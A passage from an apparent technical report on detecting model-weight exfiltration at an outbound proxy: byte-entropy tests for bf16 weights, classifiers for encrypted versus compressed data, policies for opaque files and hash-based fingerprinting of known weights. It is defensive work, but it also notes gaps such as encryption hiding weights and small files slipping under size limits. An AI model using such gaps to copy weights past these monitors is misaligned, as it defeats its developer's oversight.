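| 1/256 to 1/128 | 14.9% |
| 1/512 to 1/256 | 7.7% |
| Below 1/512 | 7.8% |

Each range has its own exponent value, and below 1/512 the shares keep roughly halving. Applying the entropy formula to all the shares gives 2.545 bits, out of the 8 that the format reserves for the exponent. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing models during training, reports the same figure for a standard deviation of 1. The figures agree because a different standard deviation moves the peak to other exponents but barely changes its shape.

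The sign is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so it carries 1 full bit. The fraction carries about 6.92 of its 7 bits, slightly less than the maximum because smaller numbers are a little more common within most ranges. The total is

1 + 2.545 + 6.92 ≈ 10.46 bits

so about a third of the space in a bf16 file is redundant.

### Testing alternate bytes

Computers usually store the less significant byte of a two-byte number first, an order called little-endian. In bf16, the first byte therefore holds the lowest exponent bit and the seven fraction bits, and the second holds the sign and the upper seven exponent bits. The weight 0.0137 is stored as the bytes 96 and 60, which are the backtick and less-than sign mentioned earlier.

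For the same bell curve, the first byte has an entropy of about 7.97 bits, which is nearly uniform. The second byte has only about 2.68 bits, with 1 from the sign and 1.68 from the upper exponent bits. The values 60 and 188, which differ only in the sign bit, account for 58% of the second bytes.

An ordinary entropy measurement mixes the two kinds of byte and hides most of this contrast. Their separate entropies, 7.97 and 2.68 bits, average about 5.3, but the mixed stream measures about 6.2 bits per byte. The difference of about 0.9 arises because the measurement ignores each byte's position in its pair, which adds uncertainty about the byte's value. A DLP rule that flags only data with entropy near 8 would therefore let an unencrypted bf16 model through.

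The remedy is to measure the two positions separately:

1. Take a sample of the outgoing data, such as 4 KB.
2. Put the first, third, fifth and every other odd-numbered byte in one group, and the even-numbered bytes in another.
3. Calculate the byte entropy of each group.
4. Compare the two results.

Random data scores about 7.9 in both groups, a little below 8 because each group has only 2,048 bytes. The bf16 weights score about 7.9 in one group and 2.7 in the other. The sample can come from anywhere in a tensor. If it begins in the middle of a number, the two groups' scores swap, but the gap remains.

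For 32-bit weights, the detector needs four groups instead of two, because the pattern repeats every four bytes. Three of the groups are close to uniform and the fourth again scores about 2.7. A detector can try several spacings on the same sample with little extra computation. It shouldn't look for particular byte values such as 60, since Zhu and colleagues prove that multiplying all the weights by a constant shifts each exponent by the same whole number or by one more than that.

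### Measurements on real models

Real weights follow a bell curve closely enough for the calculation to hold. The best evidence comes from research on lossless model compression. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui et al., 2025) measured an exponent entropy of about 2.6 bits in several language models and found that only around 40 of the 256 possible exponent values occurred. The signs and fractions were almost incompressible. The paper's compression method, DFloat11, reduced Llama-3.1-405B from 812 GB to 551 GB, or 68% of its original size.

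*ZipServ* (2026) reports an exponent entropy of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The three most common exponents covered more than 67% of the weights and the top seven more than 95%, compared with 73% and 98% for a bell curve. Zhu and colleagues measured 2.58 to 2.70 bits in six groups of weights from Nemotron-H-8B. Both sets of measurements are slightly higher than the bell curve's 2.545 bits, probably because trained models contain more unusually large weights.

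*ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by compressing five bf16 models, with the exponents separated from the other bits. The models shrank to between 66.3% and 67.4% of their original size. The exponents shrank to about a third of their size, while the signs and fractions hardly shrank. The theoretical limit for weights that follow a bell curve is 10.46 bits out of 16, or 65.4%.

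Their results for ordinary compressors also support the figure for mixed bytes. Zstd, a general-purpose program, compressed a Llama 3.1 model to 77.7% of its original size, close to the roughly 78% implied by 6.2 bits out of 8. It compressed a 32-bit model to 92.3%, against 92% from the equivalent calculation with four bytes. LZ4 saved nothing on either model because it looks only for repeated sequences. A defender who tests for noise by checking whether a file compresses will therefore get different answers from the two programs.

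Hershcovitch and colleagues also randomly shuffled a model's weights and compressed its exponents again. The result changed by at most 0.05%, so the order of the exponents adds almost no redundancy beyond how often each one occurs. *NeuralZip* (2026) reports some regularity among neighbouring exponents, and different exponent distributions in different groups of weights. For detection, though, simple counts of byte values capture most of the redundancy.

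Some models are even easier to recognise because the last bits of each weight are zeros. This happens when developers round the weights after training or convert them from a smaller format to a larger one. Hershcovitch and colleagues call these models "clean". T5 Base, a 32-bit example, shrank to 33.7% of its original size, and two of its four byte positions compressed to almost nothing.

### Why 8-bit and 4-bit weights are harder

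Smaller formats remove much of the unused exponent space. A common fp8 format, E4M3, has 1 sign bit, 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found about 2 to 3 bits of information in the exponents of the models it examined, but this fp8 format has only 4 exponent bits. A rough estimate of the information in each weight is 1 bit for the sign, 2.5 for the exponent and 2.9 for the fraction, which totals 6.4 bits out of 8, or 80%.

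Measured savings are a little smaller. Heilper and Singer (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components*, reduced an fp8 version of Llama-3-70B to 83% of its size, based on the file sizes in their results, although their text also mentions 55% to 70% for fp8 tensors. Yang and colleagues saved 9.8% to 14.8% on language models, including a reduction of DeepSeek-R1 from 623 GB to 530 GB, and up to 26.9% on models that generate images or video.

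The loss of the alternating pattern matters more for detection than the loss of redundancy. Each fp8 weight is a single byte, so there are no separate byte positions to compare. Positive and negative weights of the same size are about equally common, so each byte value should occur about as often as the value that differs only in its sign bit. This symmetry may still be useful for detection, but there seems to be no published test of how well it separates fp8 weights from other files.

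In 4-bit formats, even the possible values occur nearly equally often. *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026) describes two of these formats, NVFP4 and MXFP4, which both use 1 sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit. Each group of 16 weights in NVFP4, or 32 in MXFP4, shares an 8-bit scale factor. The scale stretches each group to fill the available range, which spreads its weights over most of the 16 possible codes. OpenAI chose MXFP4 for the weights of its GPT-OSS models, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026).

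Heilper and Singer tried to compress 4-bit values and found them close to uniformly random. Only the scale factors were compressible. In an NVFP4 version of DeepSeek-R1, the scales took up 39 GB of 395 GB and compressed to 55% of their original size, which saved about 5% of the total.

Other 4-bit methods preserve more of the bell curve. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that compression still reduced models quantised with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, to between 85% and 91% of their quantised size, but did not shrink quantised GGUF models at all.

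| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Size after lossless compression |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 1, 8, 7 | 66–68% |
| fp32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 83% |
| fp16 | 1, 5, 10 | 84–85% |
| fp8 language models | 1, 4, 3 | 83–90% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | Integer codes with scales | 85–91% |
| NVFP4 | 1, 2, 1, with scales | about 95% |
| Quantised GGUF | Integer codes with scales | about 100% |

The fp32 and fp16 rows leave out clean models. Compressed size doesn't directly measure how easy a format is to detect. An fp32 model shrinks less than a bf16 one because it has more fraction bits, but one byte in four is just as predictable. In the fp16 models, the more predictable byte of each pair still carried about 5.5 bits, so the gap between the two groups of bytes is smaller than in bf16 but easy to measure.

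A detector can sometimes recognise a 4-bit model even when its histogram is flat. One simple GGUF format puts a two-byte scale before every 16 bytes of weights, so a detector could look for a pattern that repeats every 18 bytes, much as it examines alternate bytes in bf16. Many 4-bit models also contain tensors in larger formats. The version of Kimi K2 described earlier kept its attention layers at 16 bits, so samples from those layers should show the usual contrast. Neither method works on a fragment that contains only 4-bit values if the format stores its scales elsewhere. For these models, the header is much better evidence than the weight values because its structure is the same at any precision.

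### Fragment classifiers

A trained classifier might combine these clues better than fixed thresholds. Forensic researchers have built such classifiers for years to identify fragments of deleted or damaged files, but nobody appears to have published one tested on model weights. *FiFTy* (2019), a neural network, concentrates on everyday file types such as camera images. De Gaspari and colleagues used 16 file types, among them zip archives, PDFs and MP3s. Google's Magika can identify whole PyTorch files, but its announcement reports no test on fragments from the middle of a file.

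FiFTy's results give some reason to expect that bf16 weights would be easy to identify. Given 4,096-byte fragments, FiFTy identified 98.9% of those from one of Sony's raw camera formats but only 49.5% of those from HEIC, a heavily compressed image format. A classifier seems to do well when the format leaves structure in the bytes, and bf16 leaves a lot of it. By the same reasoning, NVFP4 values would resemble the compressed types that are hard to identify. Both predictions need testing, and a fair test would have to include other floating-point data.

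Classification speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. *File Fragment Classification using Light-Weight Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports a rate of 0.05 minutes per gigabyte, at which the full 2 TB model would take 100 minutes. That is too slow for the 27-minute transfer considered earlier, but a detector could read just one 4 KB sample from each megabyte, which would reduce the work by a factor of about 250.

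### Harmless data with the same pattern

The alternate-byte test recognises arrays of floating-point numbers, only some of which are weights. Researchers disagree about why exponents cluster. Hershcovitch and colleagues suggest that weights start small and training rarely changes them much. Yang and colleagues attribute the clustering to random noise in training and call it a statistical law of trained models. If this noise were the whole explanation, clustered exponents would be good evidence of a trained model.

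Zhu and colleagues show that floating-point exponents cluster even without training. Each step down in exponent covers an interval half as wide, so it contains about half as many values unless values pile up near zero. Most quantities also have few extremely large values. The exponents therefore cluster for almost any continuous quantity, including random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution.

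Embeddings are the most troublesome source of false alarms. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a piece of text or an image, and companies routinely send large collections of them to databases used for search. Many systems scale each embedding to a length of 1. If an embedding has 1,024 numbers, their typical magnitude is then about 1/32, or 0.03, which is close to that of the weights in the example above. Embeddings also usually contain both positive and negative numbers, and neighbouring numbers need not be related. Embeddings stored in bf16 can therefore pass every test that weights pass.

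Activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it runs, are similar. In Nemotron-H-8B, Zhu and colleagues found exponent entropies from 0.63 bits, in a group that was 93% zeros, to 3.91 bits. Gradients and optimiser states, which a developer needs to continue training, also compress well. In one experiment, Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed them to 47% and 54% of their original size, respectively. An alarm on those files would be useful even though they aren't weights, because they usually accompany an unfinished model.

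Scientific arrays and sensor recordings are easier to rule out. In a weather simulation, neighbouring points have similar temperatures, so their exponents form long runs. Shuffling the numbers breaks up these runs and makes the exponents harder to compress, whereas Hershcovitch and colleagues found that shuffling made practically no difference to how well weights compressed. Many physical measurements, such as distances and pressures, are never negative, so their sign bit never changes. A detector that checks the order and the signs should exclude much of this data. Noisy measurements centred on zero, such as the residual errors of an experiment, could still be mistaken for weights.

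Checks of a file's header and byte pattern cannot rule out openly released models, because those files also contain real weights. Hershcovitch and colleagues report that Hugging Face held 1.3 million models in August 2024 and served about 6 petabytes of data a day. When an engineer copies one of those models to a rented server, these checks cannot distinguish it from a secret model. Identifying the model requires comparing the file with known weights.

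How much these look-alikes matter depends on the organisation. A law firm rarely sends out gigabytes of floating-point numbers, so an analyst there could reasonably investigate every alert. An AI developer may send out embeddings, activations and public models every day, so an alert based on the byte pattern alone would usually be false. The test is more useful there as a first filter, to pick out the few large uploads worth comparing with the company's own models.

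## Telling encrypted data from compressed data

Compressed and encrypted files both have an entropy near 8 bits per byte, but inspection software can unpack a zip archive and look for weights inside, whereas it can't read an encrypted file without the key. A complete archive is easy to recognise by its header. Fragments and formats that the software doesn't know are harder to tell from encrypted data.

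Researchers have become fairly good at telling encrypted data from compressed data when they have a sample of several kilobytes. But no test can show what an encrypted file contains, however large the sample.

### Why encrypted data looks random

A common way to encrypt a file is to generate a long series of unpredictable bits from the key, called the keystream, and combine it with the file's bits. The software flips a bit in the file where the keystream has a 1 and leaves it alone where the keystream has a 0. In typical bf16 weights, two values, one of which is 60, make up 58% of the second bytes. If the keystream byte combined with a 60 is equally likely to be any of the 256 values, the encrypted byte is too. The same is true of a byte from a photograph, so encryption removes the skewed pattern that gives away bf16 weights.

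The keystream isn't truly random, because the computer calculates it from a short key. Cryptographers therefore ask whether any test could notice the difference. Suppose a test reads some data and answers either "encrypted" or "random". Its advantage is

advantage = |P("encrypted", given encrypted data) − P("encrypted", given random bytes)|

A cipher is sound in this sense if no test that finishes in a realistic time has an advantage noticeably above zero. Nobody has proved this for AES, the standard cipher, but cryptographers have searched for such a test for more than two decades without practical success. The definition rules out a detector for encrypted weights. If software could tell encrypted weights from encrypted photographs, it could tell at least one of them from random bytes, and the cipher would be broken.

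*Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking* (2025) points out that nobody can compress strongly encrypted data or usefully split it into chunks based on its content. But encryption does not hide length. In the backup services it examines, the server learns the length of each compressed chunk but not its contents. A 5 GB shard is still about 5 GB after encryption, and 400 unreadable files of that size would be suspicious at a company with a 2 TB model.

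Parts of an encrypted file may also be readable. Ordinary encrypted zip archives, for example, leave the names and sizes of their contents unencrypted. A defender should check for this metadata before running statistical tests, because a file name ending in .safetensors is better evidence of model weights than any randomness test.

If tests find a clear pattern, the data is not purely the output of a sound cipher. If they find no pattern, the data may be encrypted, but it could also be well compressed or consist of random numbers for a simulation. It could even be unencrypted weights, because the values in some 4-bit formats are close to uniformly random.

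### Entropy thresholds and sample length

Byte entropy has a maximum of 8 bits, but a short sample of random data scores well below that. A 512-byte sample reaches 8 only if each of the 256 byte values occurs exactly twice. In a typical random sample of this size, about 35 values don't occur at all and others occur four or five times, which lowers the entropy to about 7.6.

For longer samples of *n* random bytes, a good approximation is

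H ≈ 8 − 255 ÷ (2*n* ln 2)

The formula gives an entropy of 7.91 bits per byte for a fragment of 2,048 bytes, 7.978 for 8,192 bytes and 7.997 for 65,536 bytes (64 KiB). *EnCoD* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2020) reports nearly the same values for encrypted fragments and compares them with values for fragments of common file types.

| Fragment size | Encrypted, median | Encrypted, middle half | Zip, median | JPEG, median |
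|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 7.591 | 7.569–7.613 | 7.584 | 7.548 |
| 2,048 bytes | 7.908 | 7.903–7.914 | 7.904 | 7.873 |
| 8,192 bytes | 7.978 | 7.976–7.979 | 7.975 | 7.945 |

A single threshold therefore does not work for all fragment lengths. A threshold of 7.9 would miss every encrypted 512-byte fragment in this experiment, because the highest score among them was 7.709. The same threshold would flag at least three quarters of the 8,192-byte JPEG and PDF fragments.

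Setting a separate threshold for each length helps only a little. At 512 bytes, the medians for zip and encrypted data differ by 0.007 bits, while the middle half of the encrypted fragments spans 0.044 bits. At 8,192 bytes, both figures are 0.003 bits. Longer samples are easier to classify because their scores vary less, even though the medians are closer together.

### Chi-square and randomness suites

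The chi-square test compares how often each byte value occurs with how often it should occur in uniform data. For a sample of *L* bytes, the expected count is *E* = *L*/256, and the score is

χ² = Σ (*Nᵢ* − *E*)² ÷ *E*

where *Nᵢ* is the actual count of value *i*. In a 1,024-byte sample, each value should occur 4 times, so a value that occurs 10 times adds (10 − 4)² ÷ 4 = 9 to the score.

Random data has an expected score of 255 with a standard deviation of about 22.6, whatever the length of the sample. *HEDGE* (Casino, Choo and Patsakis, 2019) reports average scores between 254.96 and 255.37 for encrypted samples from 1 KB to 64 KB. One threshold can therefore be used for encrypted data of many lengths, which is an advantage over entropy.

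The chi-square score for compressed data does depend on length. Suppose zip data has 0.003 bits per byte less entropy than random data, as the medians at 8,192 bytes suggest, and that the bias is the same throughout the file. The bias would add about 2 points to the score at 512 bytes, far too little to notice. It would add about 34 points (1.5 standard deviations) at 8 KB and about 270 points (12 standard deviations) at 64 KB. This rough estimate explains why researchers get good results at 64 KB and struggle with single network packets.

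Chi-square, like entropy, ignores the order of the bytes. A file that counts repeatedly from 0 to 255 has a chi-square score of zero, which is suspicious only because random data is almost never that even. Randomness test suites add tests that take order into account. The best known is NIST's SP 800-22, which contains 15 tests for checking random number generators.

One test in the suite divides the data into blocks and checks whether each contains about as many ones as zeros. Another keeps a running total, adding one for each one and subtracting one for each zero, and checks how far the total strays from zero. The approximate entropy test counts short overlapping bit patterns and checks whether a pattern helps to predict the next bit. Each test calculates the probability that random data would deviate at least this much from the expected result, and the usual rule is to reject the data as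 non-random if that probability is below 1%.

Running more tests makes a random sample more likely to fail one by chance. If 15 independent tests each reject 1% of random samples, about 14% of random samples will fail at least one, so researchers have to decide how many failures to tolerate. Some of the tests also cannot run on short fragments.

### HEDGE and the length of the packet

HEDGE combines chi-square with the three NIST tests described above. It labels data as encrypted only if the data passes every check. Casino and colleagues designed it for individual packets, so it needs neither the header nor the rest of the file.

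They collected images, PDFs, text, MP3s, video and program files, then compressed each file with four programs (ZIP, RAR, BZIP2 and GZIP) and encrypted it with two ciphers, AES and Camellia, at three key lengths each. Half the test samples were encrypted and half compressed. With its most tolerant setting, HEDGE produced these results, with the two error columns recalculated as shares of each class:

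| Sample size | Encrypted data missed | Compressed data labelled encrypted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 6.6% | 56.0% | 68.7% |
| 2 KB | 6.6% | 42.4% | 75.5% |
| 4 KB | 6.5% | 30.2% | 81.7% |
| 8 KB | 6.6% | 21.0% | 86.2% |
| 16 KB | 6.3% | 14.0% | 89.9% |
| 32 KB | 6.7% | 7.8% | 92.8% |
| 64 KB | 6.4% | 4.2% | 94.7% |

As samples get longer, the share of encrypted data that HEDGE misses barely changes, because its thresholds reject a fixed share of random-looking samples. Almost all the improvement in accuracy comes from compressed data, whose small irregularities add up over a longer sample. At 1 KB, HEDGE labels about two thirds of all samples correctly but mislabels more than half the compressed ones, which matters because an office network carries a lot of compressed data.

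A stricter setting reduced the errors on compressed data at 64 KB from 4.2% to 2.0%, but it made HEDGE miss nearly half the encrypted samples. On another group's 1 KB data set, HEDGE reached 70.6%, compared with 66.9% for that group's own neural network. This was an improvement, but still far too low for a rule that blocks packets.

Accuracy also depends on the type of file that was compressed. At 64 KB, HEDGE correctly identified all the compressed text and program files, but PDFs and MP3s were harder to identify because they were already compressed before being archived. Most of the bits in a bf16 weight are also incompressible, so an archive of weights may resemble a zipped MP3 more than a zipped text file. This is a guess, because HEDGE's data set contained no weights.

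### EnCoD and learned classifiers

Entropy and chi-square each reduce the 256 byte counts to one number. EnCoD, De Gaspari and colleagues' classifier, feeds all 256 counts to a small neural network, which can learn that a particular compression format produces some byte values slightly more often than others. One version distinguishes encrypted data from a single known format, and another is also meant to identify the format.

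For their 2020 paper, De Gaspari and colleagues collected 200 million fragments of 512 bytes to 8 KB from eight types of data: AES-encrypted files, zip, gzip, rar, PNG, JPEG, MP3 and PDF. They report 86% accuracy on 512-byte fragments and over 90% on 2 KB fragments. At 8 KB, accuracy was up to 94% for zip and gzip, up to 100% for formats such as JPEG and MP3, and above 85% for every type. HEDGE, the NIST suite and chi-square all did worse on the full mix of formats.

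EnCoD was also much faster, taking about 0.46 milliseconds per sample, compared with 100 for the NIST suite and 440 for HEDGE. If a detector took one sample from every megabyte of a 5 GB shard, EnCoD would need 2.3 seconds, the NIST suite over eight minutes and HEDGE about 37 minutes. Casino and colleagues describe a shortcut that stops HEDGE once a sample fails one test, but encrypted data usually passes them all, so the shortcut saves little time on the files a defender cares about most.

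Some of the accuracy may be due to the group's choice of files. All the archives contained Wikipedia text. The PNG fragments had a median entropy below 3 bits, which is surprisingly low for a format that uses the same compression algorithm as zip. The paper cites a project on unrecognisable images that fool neural networks as their source, so they may not represent ordinary pictures. In a different collection, however, *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (Ineza, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) found that PNG had the most uniform byte values of eleven formats.

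In 2021 the group extended the data to 400 million fragments and 16 types, including Microsoft Office files and five video formats, which made the task harder. According to the abstract, accuracy at telling encrypted from compressed data ranged from about 82% at 512 bytes to about 92% at 8 KB, although the introduction repeats the earlier 86%. When the classifier also had to name the format of a 2 KB fragment, its accuracy was 83%, down from 90% in the first study. It mistook a sizable share of the video fragments for encrypted data, but those fragments all came from a single YouTube video that the researchers converted into the other video formats.

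The most important exception is xz, a format with very strong compression. Every method performed at about chance on 2 KB xz fragments, and EnCoD reached only about 70% at 8 KB. De Gaspari and colleagues therefore left xz out of the combined figures, including the 92%. They also suspect that relying on byte counts alone limits how well any classifier can perform. This is plausible because better compression leaves fewer patterns for a classifier to detect.

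### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ransomware detection faces a similar problem, since ransomware encrypts a victim's files and the defender wants to notice quickly. Ineza and colleagues converted the byte counts of 26,482 files in eleven formats into 16-by-16 images, one per file, and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier separated unencrypted files from fully encrypted ones with 100% accuracy in every format.

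The experiment was easier than EnCoD's, which may explain some of the large apparent improvement. The classifier had the byte counts of the whole file rather than 8 KB of it, and the formats included no zip, 7z or xz archives. Detecting ransomware is also easier than inspecting uploads at an outbound proxy. Ransomware changes a file already on the computer, so software can compare the result with what a spreadsheet or photograph should look like. A proxy that receives an unfamiliar upload may have nothing to compare it with.

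The study also explains why thresholds should depend on file type. As the researchers encrypted more of an old-style Excel file, its entropy rose by about 0.35 bits for each additional tenth. The entropy of an MP4 video rose by only 0.0036 bits per tenth because it was already close to the maximum, so an entropy alarm that works well for spreadsheets is almost useless for video.

When only part of a file is encrypted, an average over the whole file hides that part. Ineza and colleagues therefore divided each file into 10 KB chunks, classified each chunk, and set a separate limit on suspicious chunks for each file type. On fully encrypted files, this approach was right 93% of the time for PDFs, 94% for old-style Excel files, 97.5% for Word files and 100% for JPEGs and MP4s. The method could also help a defender find an unreadable section inside a file that otherwise parses normally. However,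 it depends on knowing the file's type, which the file's name may not show because the sender chooses it.

*MimeLens* (Bommarito, 2026) tested the harder case of identifying a fragment's file type without knowing its position in the file. Bommarito trained neural networks on pieces taken from random positions in files. The best version identified the correct type, out of 99 possible types, for 26.6% of 980 blocks of 4 KB from the middle of files. This was more than twice the score of libmagic or Google's Magika. A version that reads raw bytes scored zero on blocks from zip, 7z, JPEG and encrypted files.

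Bommarito's zero doesn't contradict EnCoD's results. EnCoD was trained on millions of compressed and encrypted fragments for a narrower task, while Bommarito's system had to choose among many labels and was trained on a much broader mix of files. His result shows that training a general file identifier won't also solve this problem.

Bommarito also gave the system 1,000 blocks from an encrypted disk. It labelled 99.3% of them as generic binary data, with an average confidence of 93.5%. This label is safe but not very informative, because the system also gives it to ordinary files that fit no other type. He recommends that software first set aside blocks that look compressed or encrypted, name the type of a remaining block only when its confidence is high, and label everything else "opaque". This design suits outbound inspection better than making the software guess between "zip" and "encrypted".

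None of the newer work seems to overturn the results from 2019 to 2021. Classifiers can separate encrypted data from most compressed formats if they have enough of it, but the output of the best compressors is still hard to distinguish from encrypted data. This literature still has no published test on compressed model weights. A model developer could fill that gap fairly easily by compressing its own shards and running the tests on them.

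### A randomness rule on a national network

Most of these experiments used balanced collections of files, so they give little idea of how often a randomness rule would disrupt ordinary traffic. The best available evidence comes from China's national firewall. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe et al., 2023) examines a rule that blocked connections whose first packet looked entirely random. TLS connections begin with a readable handshake, so they don't fit that description.

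Wu and colleagues inferred the rule by sending specially made packets between computers inside and outside China and recording which connections failed. They found that the firewall identified encrypted traffic by elimination. It exempted a connection if the first packet matched a known protocol, contained enough readable text, or averaged at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 ones per byte (random data averages 4). It could block any connection that met none of these conditions.

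The researchers then applied the inferred rule to live traffic at a US university and estimated that it would block about 0.6% of normal connections. The actual firewall examined only about a quarter of connections, and only those to certain data centres, possibly to limit such mistakes. According to slides by Wu and colleagues, the blocking lasted from 6 November 2021 to 15 March 2023.

The 0.6% estimate is probably too low for a company's proxy. According to the slides, 89% of the university's traffic was exempt because it matched TLS. If this share applies to connections, the rule would block about one in twenty of the others. A proxy that decrypts TLS can't use that exemption. It has to judge the photographs, archives and videos inside, which, like encrypted data, contain about as many ones as zeros. The rule was crude even compared with the tests above, so a company could do better,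 but it shouldn't expect a rate as low as 0.6% unless it first recognises most of its traffic by other means.

### What to do with opaque data

A defender doesn't need to begin with a randomness test. Suppose an engineer uploads a 5 GB file called results.bin. The inspection software could handle it like this:

1. It looks for a known header and tries to parse the file. If the file is an archive, the software unpacks it and inspects the contents.
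2. If parsing fails, it takes several 64 KB samples from different parts of the file and calculates their chi-square scores.
3. If the scores are far above 255, the file is probably in an unfamiliar but unencrypted format, and the alternate-byte test for weights is worth running.
4. If most scores are close to 255, the software labels the file opaque and applies the company's policy.

Under this procedure, telling encrypted data from compressed data matters less than the research might suggest, because software can decode a complete xz archive even though classifiers struggle with its fragments. The software needs statistical tests mainly when it sees only part of a file or doesn't know the format. De Gaspari and colleagues advise against basing an automatic decision, such as dropping a connection, on any single test alone, so a policy should also consider the sender, destination and size.

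The company then has four main choices for the opaque files. It can block them by default, require the sender to deposit a copy of the key (key escrow), allow them to go only to named destinations, or let them through and log them. The drawbacks of each choice depend considerably on what the data is.

| Type of data | Block by default | Require escrowed keys | Allow named destinations only | Log only |
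|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | Stops most encrypted backups | Works for the company's own backups, but a stolen key store exposes them all | Cheap, because backups usually go to a few fixed accounts | Routine transfers fill the log |
| Media | Little effect on ordinary files; stops copy-protected video | Fails if a film studio or other licensor holds the keys | Manageable for regular distributors, awkward for one-off recipients | Few entries if software can decode ordinary media |
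| Software packages | Little effect on standard packages; stops encrypted firmware and installers | Works for packages the company builds, but not for a supplier's encrypted files | Cheap, because most packages go to a few registries | Few entries, mostly around releases |
| Customer data | Stops files that a contract requires staff to encrypt | May break a promise that only the customer has the key | The list grows with every new customer | Creates a sensitive record of who exchanges files with whom |

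Blocking is the only one of these choices that stops an unreadable copy of the weights without relying on a key or a list, but it is also the most disruptive. Backup services are the clearest example, since their software commonly splits files into chunks, then compresses and encrypts them before uploading them, so a network inspection point can't parse them. Blocking encrypted customer data could also make security worse if employees respond by sending the same files unencrypted.

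With escrow, the inspection point retrieves the deposited key, decrypts a copy of the file, checks it and then forwards the original. Modern encryption tools usually include a value that shows whether decryption succeeded, so the software can detect a wrong key. If the decrypted file is itself opaque, the software has to apply the same policy again. The key store needs at least as much protection as the data, because an intruder who copies it could read every file the company has sent. Escrow best suits automated jobs that the company controls from end to end.

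A list of named destinations takes much less effort, particularly for backups. Each entry has to identify an account rather than a cloud provider, for the same reason that exemptions from TLS inspection do. The company also has to trust whoever controls the account. If an intruder takes over the backup account, every opaque upload to it still complies with the policy.

Logging interrupts nobody and gives investigators a record to use later. A useful entry records the time, machine, account, destination, size and test results. Logging won't stop a transfer that takes 27 minutes, so it is a weak main defence for weights. But it is a sensible first step because few companies know how much opaque data they send. From a few weeks of logs, a company could learn which backup jobs, suppliers and customers need exceptions before it turns on blocking.

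A model developer will probably need more than one policy. Servers that can read the weights have few legitimate reasons to send opaque files, so it is reasonable to block those files by default, with a short list of named exceptions. Escrow could cover the servers' backups. On office laptops, the same rule would interrupt people all day. It would be less disruptive to allow large opaque files only to named destinations and log the small ones, as long as someone totals the small files by account. Otherwise, a sender could get around the size limit by sending many small files.

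## Matching outbound data against fingerprints of known weights

A developer has the exact bytes of its own model, so it can compute fingerprints of them in advance and compare outgoing data with those fingerprints. A match identifies the specific model, which lets the developer distinguish a secret model from the public ones that engineers copy every day. Checks of headers and byte patterns cannot make this distinction.

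Matching is difficult because the bytes may change before they reach the inspection point. A program may save the file with a different header, an upload tool may cut it into parts, and further training may adjust the weights. Matching methods differ mainly in which of these changes they tolerate. The more tolerant ones usually need a larger index or raise more false alarms.

### Whole-file hashes

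SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte value, and two different files practically never produce the same one. For the 2 TB model in 400 shards, the developer stores 400 values, or 12,800 bytes. If the proxy hashes an outgoing file and gets one of these values, the file is a registered shard.

Changing a single bit produces a completely different fingerprint, so this method finds only exact copies. Exact copies are common, however. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), which later became *ZipLLM*, found that 1.18 million of the 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face duplicated another file, often because users had re-uploaded a model without changing it. Someone who uploads a secret model by accident would probably leave it unchanged too.

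### Fixed blocks and rolling hashes

To recognise part of a weight file, the developer can split the file into 64 KiB blocks and hash each one. If somebody changes one weight, only one block stops matching. But adding one byte to the header shifts all the later data, so every block after it stops matching.

Upload tools that split files into parts cause the same problem. An 8 MB part holds 122 full blocks with 4,608 bytes left over, so the next part begins in the middle of a block and none of its blocks match. The proxy has to reassemble the upload or look for registered blocks at every possible position.

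A rolling hash makes the search at every position affordable. It treats a run of bytes as the digits of one long number. To move along by one byte, the software subtracts the oldest digit, multiplies by the base and adds the newest digit. In base ten with a three-digit window, moving along the digits 2718 turns 271 into

(271 − 200) × 10 + 8 = 718

Each step takes a few operations, regardless of the window's length. The detector still has to look up a value for every byte, or 1.25 billion lookups a second on a 10-gigabit link.

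### Content-defined chunking

Content-defined chunking avoids most of those lookups by letting the data determine where to cut. Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm* describes the version in Xet, the company's storage system. The software keeps a 64-bit number *h* and updates it for each byte *b*:

h = 2h + TABLE[b]

TABLE is a fixed list of 256 random-looking numbers, and the software discards anything that overflows 64 bits. The software cuts the file wherever the top 16 bits of *h* are all zero, which happens about once every 2¹⁶ = 65,536 bytes. It never makes a chunk smaller than 8 KiB, except at the end of a file, and forces a cut at 128 KiB. It then computes a cryptographic hash of each chunk. IETF's *XET* (2025), an Internet-Draft of the protocol, specifies the BLAKE3 hash function for this step.

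Doubling *h* shifts each old byte's contribution one bit to the left, and after 64 steps it has dropped off the end. Each cut therefore depends only on the preceding 64 bytes and the size limits. Inserting data into a file changes the chunk around the insertion and perhaps one neighbour, but later cuts fall at the same places in the content as before. The same property helps with matching fragments of a file. An 8 MB upload part contains about 120 chunks, and all but a few at the ends should match.

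Small changes scattered throughout the file defeat this method. A 64 KiB chunk holds 32,768 bf16 weights, and changing any of them changes the hash. If further training alters one weight in 100,000 at random, about 72% of the chunks still match, but at one in 10,000 only about 4% do.

Smaller chunks are more likely to still match after the weights are edited. With 4 KiB chunks, about 81% would still match after a change to one weight in 10,000, but the index would need 16 times as many entries. Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) describes the same trade-off in storage, where using the smallest chunks would find the most duplicates but create too much overhead.

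### Winnowing

Chunking can also miss a short excerpt that contains no complete chunk. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, devised a method that guarantees a match for any shared stretch above a chosen length. They used it to find plagiarism, mostly in programming assignments. It works as follows:

1. Compute a rolling hash for every run of *k* consecutive bytes.
2. Slide a window across the results, covering *w* hashes at a time.
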